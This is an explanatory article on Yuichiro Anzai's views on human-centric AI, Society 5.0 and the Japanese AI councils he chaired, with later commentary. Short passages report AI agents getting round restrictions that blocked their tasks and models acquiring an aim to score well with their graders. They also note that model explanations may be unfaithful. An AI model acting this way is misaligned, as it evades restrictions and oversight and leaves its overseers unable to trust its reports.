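# Yuichiro Anzai's public statements on human-centric AI, Society 5.0 and governance

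## Anzai's career and the councils he chaired

Yuichiro Anzai (安西祐一郎) is a Japanese cognitive scientist and former president of Keio University who chaired the Japanese government's main expert councils on artificial intelligence from 2016 into the early 2020s. The government published its AI technology strategy in 2017 and adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019. Human-centric AI is the view that people set the goals AI serves, and that its use must respect their dignity and rights. Anzai spoke about these matters both as a cognitive scientist and as a committee chair, and his statements as a scientist do not always match what he approved as chair.

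### A scientist of learning

Anzai received his doctorate in 1974 from Keio, a private university in Tokyo. According to *Yuichiro Anzai*, an English profile from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, he was a postdoctoral fellow in psychology and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1976 to 1978, and returned as a visiting assistant professor in 1981–82.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, taught at Carnegie Mellon in the same two fields. In 1979 he and Anzai published *The Theory of Learning by Doing* in *Psychological Review*, based on the record of one person who solved the Tower of Hanoi several times in a row while thinking aloud. In this puzzle, discs of different sizes move one at a time between three pegs, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. The solver's strategy improved from one attempt to the next without any teaching.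 Anzai and Simon then wrote a program that added new rules to itself as it worked, and it passed through a similar series of strategies. In such research, a theory of thinking is a program that takes the same steps as the thinker, and Anzai had built such programs himself before he came to have doubts about AI.

The foundation's Japanese profile, *安西祐一郎*, says that Anzai has used the methods of information science to study learning and social interaction since the mid-1970s, and that he received a second doctorate, in philosophy, in 2018. He taught social psychology and cognitive science at Hokkaido University from 1985 to 1988, then returned to Keio as a professor of computer science. In *人工知能の未来戦略*, his slides for a symposium in Osaka, Anzai (2017) was still asking a psychologist's questions: what it means for two parties to share information, and what inner mechanisms a person or a machine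 needs to take part in an exchange.

From the 1990s he was also an administrator. He was dean of Keio's science and technology faculty for eight years and president of the university from 2001 to 2009. From 2011 to 2018 he ran the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the government agency that funds academic research in every field. He chaired the education ministry's Central Council for Education, sat on the UN Secretary-General's high-level panel on digital cooperation, and by December 2020 headed research at the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank. This experience shows in his AI statements, since much of what he told the councils concerned universities, salaries and the prospects of doctoral students.

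### The Strategic Council for AI Technology

On 12 April 2016, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a meeting of ministers and business leaders that he wanted research goals for AI and a roadmap for its industrial use within the fiscal year. He announced the Strategic Council for AI Technology (人工知能技術戦略会議), which was to write them and cut across the divisions between ministries.

Anzai's Osaka slides list the council's founding members, with Anzai as chair and Kazuo Kyuma of the Cabinet Office's science council as adviser. The other nine were two committee chairs from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and the heads of five national research agencies. Senior officials from three ministries (communications, education and science, and industry) also attended. Nobody sat on the council as a lawyer, an ethicist or a consumer representative.

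The council was supposed to coordinate AI research at the three ministries' five agencies as a "command tower", and to bring in the ministries whose industries would use the results. According to a progress report by the council's secretariat, two sub-councils did the detailed work. One brought together the directors of the three main AI research centres, and the other dealt with industry through task forces on the roadmap, training, data, and start-ups.

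The Strategic Council (2017) published its strategy on 31 March of that year and promised to check progress regularly. Other government bodies were already handling AI ethics, intellectual property and privacy, and the council said it would refer anything that needed new rules to forums such as the government's investment council. So it could set goals and press agencies to work together, but it had no power to regulate.

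By mid-2018 the council covered seven ministries and offices, with health, agriculture and transport among the newcomers. It had also set up the sub-council that later drafted the Social Principles. It still had little control over the ministries. In the minutes of 26 June 2018, the Cabinet Office's *第７回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事録* (2018), a Keidanren member complained that the draft action plan merely collected what each ministry was already doing. The secretariat conceded that nobody had properly checked whether the listed measures would reach the targets. Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, doubted that an ad hoc council could make ministries cooperate, since a dedicated medical research agency with a pooled budget had failed to do so.

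### The AI Strategy Implementation Council

Izumi told the same meeting that the government was creating a stronger body, headed by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. This became the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. Its terms of reference, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2021), make every minister a member.

Anzai chaired the AI Strategy Implementation Council (AI戦略実行会議), a subordinate expert body. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research dates his chairmanship of the Cabinet Office's AI advisory council to 2018. The communications ministry's chart *新たなＡＩの検討体制* lists only two members besides Anzai: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Atsushi Shinjo of Keio.

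Ministers, not Anzai's group, took the main decisions and adopted AI Strategy 2019 on 11 June 2019. The experts could create bodies to carry out a strategy or prepare the next one. A draft decision from that October, the Implementation Council's *「ＡＩステアリングコミッティー」の開催について* (2019), sets up a steering committee to reform the core research centres and build a network of universities around them. Two years later, the Implementation Council's *「新ＡＩ戦略検討会議」の開催について* (2021) assigned the study of a new AI strategy to a group under Kitano. Anzai is not on that group's list of members, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting him with what it wrote. Both sub-bodies usually met in private and published summaries at most.

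### Matsuo's council: successor or neighbour?

On 9 May 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading quickly, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議). Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) reported the council as new and did not mention Anzai. It first met two days later, for forty minutes at the prime minister's office, with Kishida and several of his ministers present. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists seven other members, including Kitano, a lawyer, a researcher on technology and society, the head of a cloud-computing company and the head of an agency for authors, but not Anzai.

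Matsuo's council formally existed alongside Anzai's, according to the communications ministry's chart of the new structure for AI deliberation. The chart shows both councils, each with its own chair and members, and does not mark the older one as abolished or merged. Their nearly identical Japanese names make it easy to assume that one replaced the other.

The chart shows only the formal position, and the visible work moved to bodies led by Matsuo. In July 2024 a draft decision of the AI Strategy Council, *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), set up a study group on AI rules, also under Matsuo. The Cabinet Office's *第２１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that the two bodies' interim report went to the cabinet-level innovation council in February 2025. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that Matsuo's council discussed Japan's new AI Act with Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba that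 June. The documents on generative AI and on legislation therefore came from a council that Anzai neither chaired nor belonged to.

### Society 5.0, soft law and hard regulation

The term Society 5.0 is older than all three councils. The Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in January 2016, introduced it and ran from April 2016 to March 2021. The term refers to a society that joins digital and physical space to serve both economic growth and social needs. This "super-smart society", as the plan calls it, is the fifth stage after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies.

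Kenichiro Yamanishi, chairman of Mitsubishi Electric and a vice-chair of Keidanren, went through that sequence on 7 July 2017 at a roundtable with Anzai and Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of shogi, or Japanese chess. Keidanren hosted the discussion at its Tokyo headquarters, and its managing director, Katsunori Nemoto, moderated. The federation's monthly published the text that October as *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係*, by Anzai, Habu and colleagues. Yamanishi described the mechanism as a loop in which connected devices gather data, AI analyses it, and robots or services act on the result.

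Anzai had put the idea less mechanically in a keynote nine months earlier. In *AI, ビッグデータ, IoTの研究開発とSociety5.0の実現*, Anzai (2016) asked how to create a society rooted in Japan's long history and culture that lets individuals flourish and makes the most of them.

A government can steer AI through soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that carry no legal penalty and work through voluntary adoption, reputation and existing laws. The Social Principles are one example. Minoru Kiuchi, then the science minister, described a more recent one in his slides *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (Kiuchi, 2025). Under this policy, the state writes guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's framework for advanced AI), and companies cooperate.

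Hard regulation means binding legal duties on AI developers or users, backed by penalties. Japan's amended Act on the Protection of Personal Information, in force since May 2017, is an example. It binds any company that handles personal data, including one that trains a model on such data, though it does not single out AI. Defying the regulator's orders under the act is an offence. At the roundtable, Anzai cited the act as the kind of legal change needed to put big data to practical use.

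### Telling the chair from the council

The 2017 roundtable is the fullest statement of Anzai's views on AI from his years as chair. He said there that he had spent about forty years studying how people think, learn and become expert, and had come to AI through that work. He answered at length and qualified his claims, which shows how firmly he held them. However, Keidanren published the conversation in its own magazine while campaigning for Society 5.0. The conversation also includes the views of two other speakers. Yamanishi gave the account of the five societies, and Habu made the complaint that deep learning is a black box.

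His slides are also his own words, but they are brief. One, which he first used on a panel at Carnegie Mellon and showed again in a later keynote, ends with the line "Science modest, Policy slow?" Anzai may have meant this as a complaint or a real question, and it isn't clear which from the slide alone. His slides also include other people's material. In the Osaka deck, only the page of recommendations can safely be attributed to him. It has his own copyright line, and its recommendations include recruiting talent from around the world and appointing chief digital officers. The roadmap charts before it are the council's.

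Minutes are closer to what Anzai actually said, and those of 26 June 2018 are the most revealing. The council was considering an action plan that ministries had drafted. Anzai, who chaired the meeting, repeatedly said he was speaking personally. He said that the time for debating cooperation had passed, that the measures looked to him like an extension of existing policy, and that hardly anyone had considered the position of young people, who might retrain for AI and then be discarded. He suggested paid internships for doctoral students at around 600,000 yen a month. Then he asked the members to approve the plan for the time being, subject to revision, and closed the discussion by admitting that he still felt uneasy. Izumi went further, telling Anzai that he surely did not believe Japan could win with this plan. Anzai thanked him for his powerful words and ended the meeting.

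The Cabinet Office's record of the two-hour meeting shows that Anzai, as chair, had reservations about the approved plan, although the plan alone would suggest he supported it. Officials write the drafts, members bargain over them, and a chair has to bring the meeting to a result whether or not he likes it. A council document therefore shows what Anzai was willing to accept. It is good evidence of his own views only where he makes the same point himself, as he did when he presented the roadmap's four themes at the roundtable. Izumi's remark is weaker evidence than either, because Izumi was guessing at what Anzai thought, but Anzai's own admission of unease makes the guess plausible.

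The same caution applies to the Social Principles, which were the first item on the agenda that day. The secretariat reported at length on the drafting. Anzai asked for questions, heard none, and moved on to the action plan without offering a view.

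## How Anzai distinguished people from machines

At the 2017 roundtable, the moderator asked Anzai what he thought of people's hopes and fears about AI. He began by dividing AI into two kinds, and most of what he then said about people and machines depends on that division.

### Fixed goals and open ones

The first kind of AI has a specified goal, such as beating an opponent at shogi. Anzai included in this kind the systems that help scientists make discoveries about materials, genes and cancer. The second kind has no set purpose. It would learn from data, make judgements by itself, and match or exceed people in all sorts of matters, at which point how it differs from a person becomes an ethical question. He thought that people often confuse the two, although they are qualitatively different and call for different research. In 2017 he thought practical use of the first kind was approaching,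 while the second still faced many hurdles.

Habu had already explained why a game suits a machine. Shogi offers roughly 10 to the power of 220 possibilities, too many for any program to work through. Programs instead score moves with an "evaluation function" that gives more weight to holding many pieces early in the game and more to attacking quickly near the end. Two programs can also play each other at one game per second, which gives them as much data as they need. Anzai pointed out that medicine can't generate data this way because its data has to come from living people.

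In his October 2017 keynote slides, Anzai gave his own definition of AI as a technology for giving "nearly correct solutions to NP-complete problems". A computer can quickly check an answer to such a problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. On another slide he noted that machines had proved superior in limited tasks and that the limits of machine learning were not yet visible.

His account of the first kind has held up well. In July 2026 a researcher made much the same point in archive.tw's *Recent AI breakthroughs* (2026), telling an interviewer that AI was always going to advance rapidly wherever the rules are fixed and the score is easy to verify. Mathematics is the clearest case. Software can check a formal proof line by line, and by 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

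His predictions about the second kind have proved less accurate. The systems behind such results are often general language models, which also write software, translate and answer medical questions. Developers trained one broad model and then improved it on tasks with checkable answers, so they did not need the separate line of research for each kind that Anzai had expected. The remaining hurdle is autonomy in choosing what to work on, since people still set most of the tasks.

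### Emotion, sociality and language

Anzai said that AI research had made almost no progress on emotion and sociality. People develop empathy from infancy through contact with one another, and he thought nothing like it could yet be built into a machine. He also doubted that AI could design a product that really won people over. He said AI was basically search and pattern matching, so it could find a pattern in the data and propose something, but people's feelings change with their surroundings.

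Both of Anzai's 2017 slide decks use the acronym GRAMES for the inner mechanisms that an agent needs in order to interact: goals, rewards, attention, motivation, emotion and the processing of social information. *The Theory of Interaction by Information Sharing* (Anzai, 2017) describes every participant in an interaction, including those that are not people, as a goal-directed system that adapts and draws inferences from its own point of view. On this account, emotion is one of several working parts of a mind, and engineers might build it into later machines even though the machines of 2017 lacked it.

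A few years later he was directing a government programme to build some of it. In the Cabinet Office's COVID-19-era interview *“Human-interaction platform technology” will be an advantage for Japan*, Anzai described AI that infers feelings from a combination of what a person says, their intonation and their gestures. One module separates the voices in a conversation. Its developers first wanted to use it to work out how customers felt, and the programme then offered it to hospitals to distinguish doctors' voices from patients'. In another example, AI talks to an elderly person who has been in the toilet for a long time, judges the situation and alerts a carer. He called this a very high-level field of research.

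The claim of almost no progress in reading emotions is out of date. Current language models usually recognise the mood of a message and answer in a fitting tone. At Anzai's former university, Hirotaka Osawa works on AI that reads intentions, and in Keio University's *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026) he describes his work as designing relationships. Reading emotions is different from having them, however. Anzai expected AI to lack human emotional and social abilities for some time, and a sympathetic reply can't settle whether he was right, because a system could produce one without feeling anything.

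There is an old objection to drawing the line this way. In his talk *超知能のある社会*, the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama (2025) quoted Alan Turing's comparison of the mind to an onion. Whenever we explain a function of the mind mechanically, we say it was only a skin and the real mind lies further in, but we may peel off the last skin and find nothing there. The objection applies to Anzai if empathy counts as distinctively human only until a machine displays it. It is somewhat weaker because he listed in advance the mechanisms a machine would need.

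The third gap was language. Anzai said that a shogi program cannot explain why it chose a move, whereas people can explain themselves because they think in language. Habu's complaint that deep learning is a black box concerns the same problem. Anzai thought engineers could do something about it. His Osaka slides from that May list causal explanation of what a system learns, and how it learns it, among the algorithms still to be developed.

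Anzai's account of the human side of this contrast is less certain than he made it sound. Habu told the same roundtable that players on their own cannot see how they arrive at their choices, and that a program's point of view makes the process much clearer. When Yamanishi asked whether professionals understand the machine moves they adopt, Habu answered that they probably don't really understand them. Anzai knew of similar evidence, since his October slides show a brain-imaging study of how board-game experts quickly find the best next move by intuition. Someone who picks a move in a second and explains it afterwards may be reconstructing the reasons.

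The same doubt now applies to machines. Language models can explain their answers in words, so Anzai's observation about shogi programs no longer describes AI in general. But these explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not give the considerations that actually produced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Models often leave it out, so users cannot assume that the stated reasons are the real ones.

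### The lion

After listing these gaps, Anzai questioned whether people and AI should be compared at all. He felt it was like comparing two species. A lion runs faster than a person, but nobody concludes that the lion is superior overall.

Others in Japan made similar comparisons. In a 2016 discussion in *Hitachi Hyoron*, Hitachi's technical journal, one speaker said that nobody thinks of racing a car on foot or competing with a search engine on knowledge. But not everyone in his field shared Anzai's attitude. In a conversation published by Kyoto University (2017), the computer-vision researcher Takeo Kanade recalled that when he first heard the term "artificial intelligence" in a lecture, he immediately thought that it could be done and that machines would self-evidently surpass people.

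The lion comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers general superiority from a single skill. There is also no agreed scale for ranking humans and machines. In *人間の概念を変える人工知能*, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara (2025) told a finance ministry seminar that after more than forty years in the field he still knew of no consensus on what AI is, since nobody can say clearly what intelligence is. Maruyama's talk, by contrast, includes a diagram that places human and machine intelligence on one scale with "superintelligence" above them, which requires the common measure that Anzai doubted.

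Still, the analogy becomes weaker as AI gains more skills. A lion is ahead of people in a few respects, but a single AI model now outperforms most people in a great many. An employer deciding whether a person or an AI should write a program or check a contract needs to compare them only on that task, and thinking of them as different species doesn't help. Anzai himself answered the question he had just called doubtful. He did not expect AI to surpass people in every respect for the time being, though as a scientist he could not say that it never would.

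In the October slides, Anzai listed features that the current AI boom shared with earlier ones. They included the underestimation of human intelligence and the many people who suddenly start holding forth on why humans are superior or why AI threatens them.

### Goals and anxiety

Anzai said that once engineers have solved most of the technical problems, the ultimate question is whether AI will form goals or aspirations of its own, for example whether a shogi program could ever want to play shogi. He found this hard to imagine at the time but would not rule it out. He linked the question to AI being less predictable in practice than earlier technology. Engineers could more or less predict what older machines would do with a given input, but shogi programs were already playing moves their makers had not expected. He therefore thought ethics and law would matter more.

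Habu wondered whether it would be right to make robots work all day, every day, if they ever acquired feelings and ambitions. Anzai replied that a robot that had taken on the goal of working would keep working, whereas in people, emotion is thought to control whether they continue. Even deeply absorbed experts in any field, he said, step back for a moment when they feel anxious. Anxiety is therefore useful because it regulates both mind and body. He added that thought can also control emotion, and that a human mind forms only when thought, emotion, sociality and language work together.

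This is the most original part of his argument, and later events fit it fairly well. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have sometimes gone beyond their instructions in 2025 and 2026, for instance by getting round a restriction that blocked the task. That looks much like the behaviour of Anzai's robot, which has a goal but no sense of unease. However, Anzai gave no reason to think that a machine would need feelings to stop, and developers also use time limits, requests for human approval and separate programs that monitor the agent. These safeguards sometimes fail, as anxiety does in people.

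Anzai then returned to aspirations, recalling a symposium on AI that his research-funding agency had held with the Nobel Foundation earlier that year. Someone there asked the Nobel laureate Susumu Tonegawa whether AI could win a Nobel Prize. As Anzai retold it, Tonegawa answered that it probably could once it came to want one. Anzai took this to mean that having aspirations would remain something admirable about people, and he agreed.

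The remark suggests that AI cannot do work of that standard because it lacks ambition, but the evidence since then is against this. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The prize went to people, but the system did not need ambition to do its work, and neither did the programs that have proved open conjectures. Habu was closer to the truth at the roundtable when he guessed that AI might produce research of Nobel quality after studying enough prize-winning work. Ambition may still matter for deciding which problems deserve years of effort, and people still make most of those decisions.

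The agents that overstepped their instructions also do not show that AI has acquired aspirations. Many were pursuing their assigned task by means that nobody had approved. Anzai did not discuss another possibility, which is that training can leave a model with aims its developers never intended, such as scoring well with whatever grades its answers. Such an aim is neither an assigned goal nor an ambition in Tonegawa's sense, and it can cause trouble whether or not the machine wants anything.

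### The singularity

The moderator finally raised the singularity, which he defined as the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence. Anzai attributed the interest in it to the explosive spread of deep learning. He called the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 rather extreme and saw little need to worry about it, but he declined to say it would "never" happen. He had been similarly cautious three times earlier in the conversation, about AI surpassing people, having its own goals, and winning people's hearts. By the third time, he remarked on how often he had said it.

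He also asked people to plan for a time when AIs around the world connect to one another autonomously over very fast networks, and he wanted the debate on ethics and law to start early to prepare for it. This was a better forecast than his dismissal of Kurzweil's date of 2045. Agents now divide up work and exchange messages with other agents, and many people in the field expect AI to overtake human experts well before then, though others expect a longer wait.

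### Whose word was "tool"?

Yamanishi drew a firmer line than Anzai. He said AI had already surpassed people as a means in tasks with clear goals and rules, but he doubted that even a general AI could set a legitimate end. Company managers have to account for their decisions, he argued, and a system that gives statistical answers without understanding them could not do that for them. He described AI as a "tool" for changing society and said human will decided what society to aim for.

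He applied this to the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person rather than several. Real accidents never repeat the same circumstances, so engineers could argue forever about how to program each case. Yamanishi proposed that AI hand the decision to the driver at the moment it becomes an ethical one. But the driver may have a second or less to take over. Earlier in the discussion, Yamanishi had suggested the opposite handover, with AI taking control of a car when the driver gets into danger.

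Habu doubted that AI could be creative, and he was much less cautious than Anzai about saying "never". A new idea in shogi often looks bad at first. The evaluation function might give it minus 300 or minus 500 points, and the program drops it, although the position may turn favourable ten or twenty moves later. He thought AI could imitate Bach or Rembrandt but would never come up with a *yuru-kyara*, one of the deliberately silly mascots that Japanese towns and fans invent. He also said that AI could not learn and reason at the same time, so it would not recognise a drone unless drones were in its training data.

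Most of these distinctions are now out of date. Current models can learn a new category from a few examples in a conversation and use it immediately, even though their stored parameters don't change. Their long proofs of open problems include steps that don't look promising at first. Image generators can produce silly mascots on request, although it is less certain that the public would grow fond of one.

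Anzai spoke soon after Yamanishi but did not repeat the word "tool". In the printed article, the word appears under his name only in a summary box beside his photograph. The box describes AI as a tool for breaking out of stagnation and building a better society. In the corresponding passage of the conversation he said, without calling AI a tool, that it would be more useful, and more fun, to take a positive view of the changes AI brings to industry and jobs. Keidanren's editors may have supplied the word, or Anzai may have approved it when he checked the text.

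His other statements come close to the idea without using the term. In the October slides he described the path from the first AI research to deep learning as leading to machine "support" for knowledge, and in the Cabinet Office interview he spoke of platform technologies that businesses could build into their products. The synopsis of an undated Asiatic Society of Japan lecture, *Living in the Age of AI*, compares AI's impact with that of the Industrial Revolution. It names the speaker only as "Dr. Anzai", who is very likely the same man, and the organisers may have written the text.

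One of Anzai's recorded remarks also fits badly with calling AI a tool. Kazuo Yano of Hitachi had argued in the 2016 discussion that people can use or abuse any tool, and that AI, seen as a tool, is nothing special, though it would need some regulation. Anzai told the roundtable that AI differs greatly from earlier technologies because even its makers cannot foresee what it will do. Yamanishi clearly held that AI is a tool whose ends people decide, but the evidence that Anzai shared this view is one line in a summary box.

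## Society 5.0, competitiveness and social risk

The clearest account of what Anzai wanted AI to do for Japan is the roadmap that the Strategic Council for AI Technology published in March 2017, when he was its chair. It is a council document, but he presented it himself that July at the roundtable with Habu and Yamanishi and added his own views on industry and risk.

### The 2017 roadmap

Anzai described the roadmap as an overall picture of how AI, connected devices and big data would advance between 2020 and 2030, and where they would be useful. He named four themes:

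- Productivity, in services as well as manufacturing.
- Health and care, where he called Japan an advanced testing ground and hoped for progress in drug discovery, prevention and nursing.
- Mobility. Driverless vehicles were technically well advanced, he said, but Japan still had to work out the infrastructure, the law and how the vehicles would fit in with people.
- Security, which the other three depend on.

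The council picked these fields based on how urgently society needed a solution, how much the wider economy would gain, and how much AI could contribute. The council's strategy sets no separate timetable for security, which develops alongside the other fields.

The roadmap has three phases. In the first, lasting until about 2020, each field uses AI on its own data, for example to predict when a factory machine will break down. In the second, AI and data come into general use across fields. In the third, which begins between 2025 and 2030, the fields connect into a single "ecosystem". The council imagined that by the end, factories would run without waste, everyone would have sensors for preventive medicine, people would work or relax in fully automated cars, and 80-year-olds who wanted a job would be healthy enough to do one.

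The council warned that these dates covered only what would be technically possible. Laws and public acceptance could delay actual use, although self-driving might arrive early. Some of the goals were still bold. The goal in the main text is to eliminate accidents caused by human error by 2030, but the goal in the attached chart, which Anzai showed in his Osaka slides, is only to reduce them. People still drive nearly all of Japan's cars, so eliminating these accidents by 2030 is out of reach.

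AI also did not spread in the phases the council had set out. The council expected each field to organise its own data first and connect with the others later. Instead, general language models reached offices, schools and clinics at about the same time, and most of these users had built no shared data.

### Competing through finely made products

The moderator asked Anzai how good Japanese AI was and where the country should invest. Anzai answered that industry rarely uses a learning algorithm alone and usually combines it with sensors, data, control systems and recognition technology. He said Japan was among the world's best in the technology close to hardware, but the giant American IT companies were far ahead in combining the parts to create new value.

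He therefore suggested investing in *kimekomakasa*, the fine attention to detail that had earned Japanese cars and appliances the world's trust, and building AI into such products. If Japan only tried to catch up with the American companies, he said, it would not use the strengths it had built up.

Yamanishi said Mitsubishi Electric was making its AI compact enough to run inside machines, where a quick response matters. He thought this would keep the company out of direct competition with foreign cloud companies. In its factories, networked equipment already gave workers instructions for tightening each screw and checked the result. He said quality had improved markedly.

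In his Osaka slides, Anzai advised companies to put usable technology to work immediately while aiming beyond the point where it becomes a commodity, and to develop complete solutions as well as components. Following the American management scholar Michael Porter, he defined strategy as positioning, trade-offs and fit. In his October 2017 keynote slides, he applied the same thinking to the AI boom, which he attributed to broad progress in computing and to companies that owned this technology and looked past commoditisation, rather than to deep learning alone.

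This argument is incomplete because Anzai said the American lead lay in combining technologies, and a well-made product alone does not close that lead. The council quoted a familiar complaint that Japan wins in technology and loses in business, and recommended securing international standards and patents. Anzai's own advice on complete solutions and start-ups comes closer to an answer. But Porter's idea of trade-offs requires deciding what not to do, and the action plan presented to the council in 2018 included measures for every ministry.

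Anzai ended the roundtable by warning businesses that open innovation, in which companies develop products with outside partners, could break up Japan's traditional industries and so would take considerable resolve. He wanted business leaders to recognise that Society 5.0 would also change the structure of society.

This was a pointed remark to make in the magazine of a federation whose members had a lot to lose. Yamanishi agreed at once, but his own examples were a three-dimensional road map developed with carmakers and surveying firms, and a factory platform open to competitors. In both cases established companies were cooperating, which does not necessarily break anything up.

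Anzai repeated the point to officials a year later. According to the minutes of 26 June 2018, he told the council that he saw the whole AI strategy as a trigger for restructuring industry. He wanted a single solution covering pay, posts, starting salaries and retraining, but admitted this would be hard because the existing arrangements were built into society. He also said it was not enough to help start-ups just because some had recently appeared, since Japan's employment structure hindered them.

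### Pacemakers, patients and trust

When the moderator asked what Society 5.0 needed, Anzai began with security. Household appliances, home energy systems, medical equipment and even pacemakers would be connected to the internet, and he thought the technology would be slow to spread unless these devices were safe. He asked companies to help.

He was concerned about the connection. At the June 2018 meeting, Hideyuki Tokuda, head of the national communications research institute, described a different weakness. Researchers had added visual noise to a stop sign so that a self-driving car's recognition system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Better network security does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to break into the car's computer.

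Anzai told the roundtable that the amended privacy law had made it possible to use anonymised medical records in drug discovery and research. He saw obstacles in the large amount of data that looks usable but isn't, and in people's reluctance to hand over their own. He wanted a movement in which everyone would help create the data.

Two research directors at the 2018 meeting gave reasons to doubt that public spirit would be enough. Toshio Yanagida, who ran a brain-research centre, said that hospital data was almost useless for AI analysis. He said doctors had to collect it differently, so he planned to train about five medical students a year in AI at Osaka University. Junichi Tsujii, director of another national AI centre, argued that goodwill alone does not keep data coming, and that data collection has to be tied to a business that benefits from it.

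Anzai held a similar view by then. He told the council that data already has value to whoever holds it, so collecting it all is nearly impossible. He thought it better for institutions that needed data to build up their own. This is more realistic than his 2017 position, though it leaves open what patients would get in return.

He was more careful about anonymisation. He said at the roundtable that a law in force was not enough, because people also have to trust that it protects them. In his view, whoever handles the data should show that it has been reliably anonymised and make the whole process transparent, including the organisations and individuals involved. His point is sound, because someone can occasionally identify a patient by combining an anonymous record with other information, and patients cannot check for themselves how well their records are protected. But Anzai did not say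 who should inspect the process.

Anzai treated security and privacy mainly as conditions for getting people to accept the technology. He did not discuss patients who understand the safeguards and still prefer to keep their records private.

### Jobs

The moderator also raised the fear that AI would take people's jobs. Anzai said he could understand anxiety about changes in industry and employment, but recommended a more positive attitude. He reasoned that AI could help Japan overcome the sense of social and economic stagnation caused by low birth rates and ageing.

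This makes sense where workers are scarce. Yamanishi mentioned a serious shortage of drivers, and a driverless lorry that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work. But in his October slides, Anzai also calls for support to bring AI into white-collar work, and an office worker whose tasks disappear can't easily become a driver or a nurse. In the same list, he recommends more flexible pay, easier movement between employers and faster training. These measures mostly help people whose skills are already in demand.

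The council took a similar position. It acknowledged concern about existing industries and jobs, and wanted the public to understand that AI would enrich society once the negative effects had been overcome. Its strategy does not explain how to overcome them.

At the roundtable, at the June 2018 meeting and in his 2022 speech on policy research, Anzai did not estimate job losses or propose a remedy for workers displaced by AI, though he may have done so elsewhere.

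At a meeting in June 2018, Anzai was also worried about the young people the government wanted to train in AI. Officials said that Japan was short of 50,000 advanced IT workers and 300,000 others, while existing programmes trained hundreds or thousands. According to an estimate attached to the 2017 strategy, eleven leading universities together produced only about 864 master's students and 155 doctoral students a year in AI-related fields.

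Most members responded by describing their courses and training schemes. Anzai objected that they were talking about people they wanted to use, and he feared that the trainees would later be discarded. An official from the research institute Riken had just cited a precedent from the life sciences, where Japan had trained many scientists some twenty years earlier and some were now unemployed or stuck in routine laboratory jobs.

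Anzai's scheme of paid doctoral internships was meant to prevent a repeat. The state would give the money to companies, which would expect real results, and the council would take responsibility for the students' later careers. It is the most concrete employment measure in these statements, but it would have helped future specialists rather than the workers their systems might replace.

The following March an expert proposal for the next national strategy, *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019), listed education reform first among its measures, ahead of practical applications and research. This order matches Anzai's priorities but does not show that he was responsible for it.

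### From growth to national security

By 2022 Anzai was talking less about opportunity and more about dependence on other countries. In *A New Vision for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research*, a speech to a Tokyo symposium that July, Anzai (2022) said that industrial capitalism was giving way to "data capitalism", in which control of data would mean control of the economy, government and the world. He pointed to the AI-equipped drones in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia.

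Anzai said that Japan's production of logic chips, which do the computing, was in a state of collapse and that half of all chips came from Taiwan. He asked whether Japan should rely entirely on other countries for them. The industry ministry had one world-class supercomputer for AI, and he thought the country needed several such facilities. In 2017 he had counted technology close to hardware among Japan's strengths. A country can make excellent cars and sensors with imported chips, so this doesn't contradict his warning, but dependence on imports is a weakness in the strategy he built on that strength.

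He considered the shortage of skilled people an even bigger obstacle than chips. It affected users of AI as well as researchers and developers. Computer-science graduates in Japan usually join technology suppliers, he said, so their clients have few people who understand the systems and tend to leave everything to the supplier. This may help explain why Japan was behind in combining technologies, since a hospital or factory that wants to build AI into its work needs someone who knows both AI and that work. Anzai's 2017 Osaka slides had already listed IT staff for user companies as an example of the training Japan should support.

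He also criticised governments and businesses for chasing quick results so as not to "miss the boat", while neglecting basic research and long-term training. This criticism and his call to restructure industry, employment and education together continue his complaints of June 2018.

The speech does not mention Society 5.0 or the loss of jobs to AI. At least part of this change in emphasis since 2017 probably comes from the occasion. Anzai was setting out research topics for a think tank a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, whereas his 2017 audience was a business federation that was campaigning for Society 5.0.

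### A growth programme with a social label?

Critics of Society 5.0 doubt that economic growth and social needs are as compatible as the government suggests. *Society 5.0 and MA-Infused Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper, warns that the programme could repeat the mistakes of techno-optimism and of platform capitalism, in which the companies that own digital platforms collect the data and much of the profit. This would increase inequality and environmental damage in a society meant to be human-centred.

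The paper provides no measurements from Japan. Its alternative, technology designed around *ma*, the Japanese idea of a meaningful interval or pause, is too vague to guide a budget. However, the 2017 roadmap lends the criticism some support, because it includes personalised products, dynamic pricing and virtual tourism but no plan for distributing the gains.

The journalist Jan Krikke defends Society 5.0 in Asia Times, describing AI as a service inside a feedback loop like the one Yamanishi outlined at the roundtable. In his account, society decides that the system should serve health, mobility, safety and well-being. Society 5.0 can also be defended on economic grounds, because an ageing country has fewer workers to pay for more care and so needs higher productivity even if its goals are purely social.

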